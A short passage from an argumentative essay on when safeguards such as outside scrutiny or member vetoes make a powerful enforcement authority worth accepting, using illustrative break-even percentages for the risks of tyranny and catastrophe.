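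A safeguard changes the decision only if it moves the risk of tyranny across the break-even point, as *Singleton* points out in different terms. If openness to outside scrutiny cut the added risk from 20% to 8%, the authority would become worth accepting. Cutting it from 8% to 4% would not change the decision, although it would still be well worth doing. But safeguards can also make the authority less effective. If giving every member a veto cut the added risk of tyranny from 20% to 10%, but slowed the police so much that the risk of catastrophe fell only to 6%, the break-even point would drop to 8% and the authority would still not be worth accepting.
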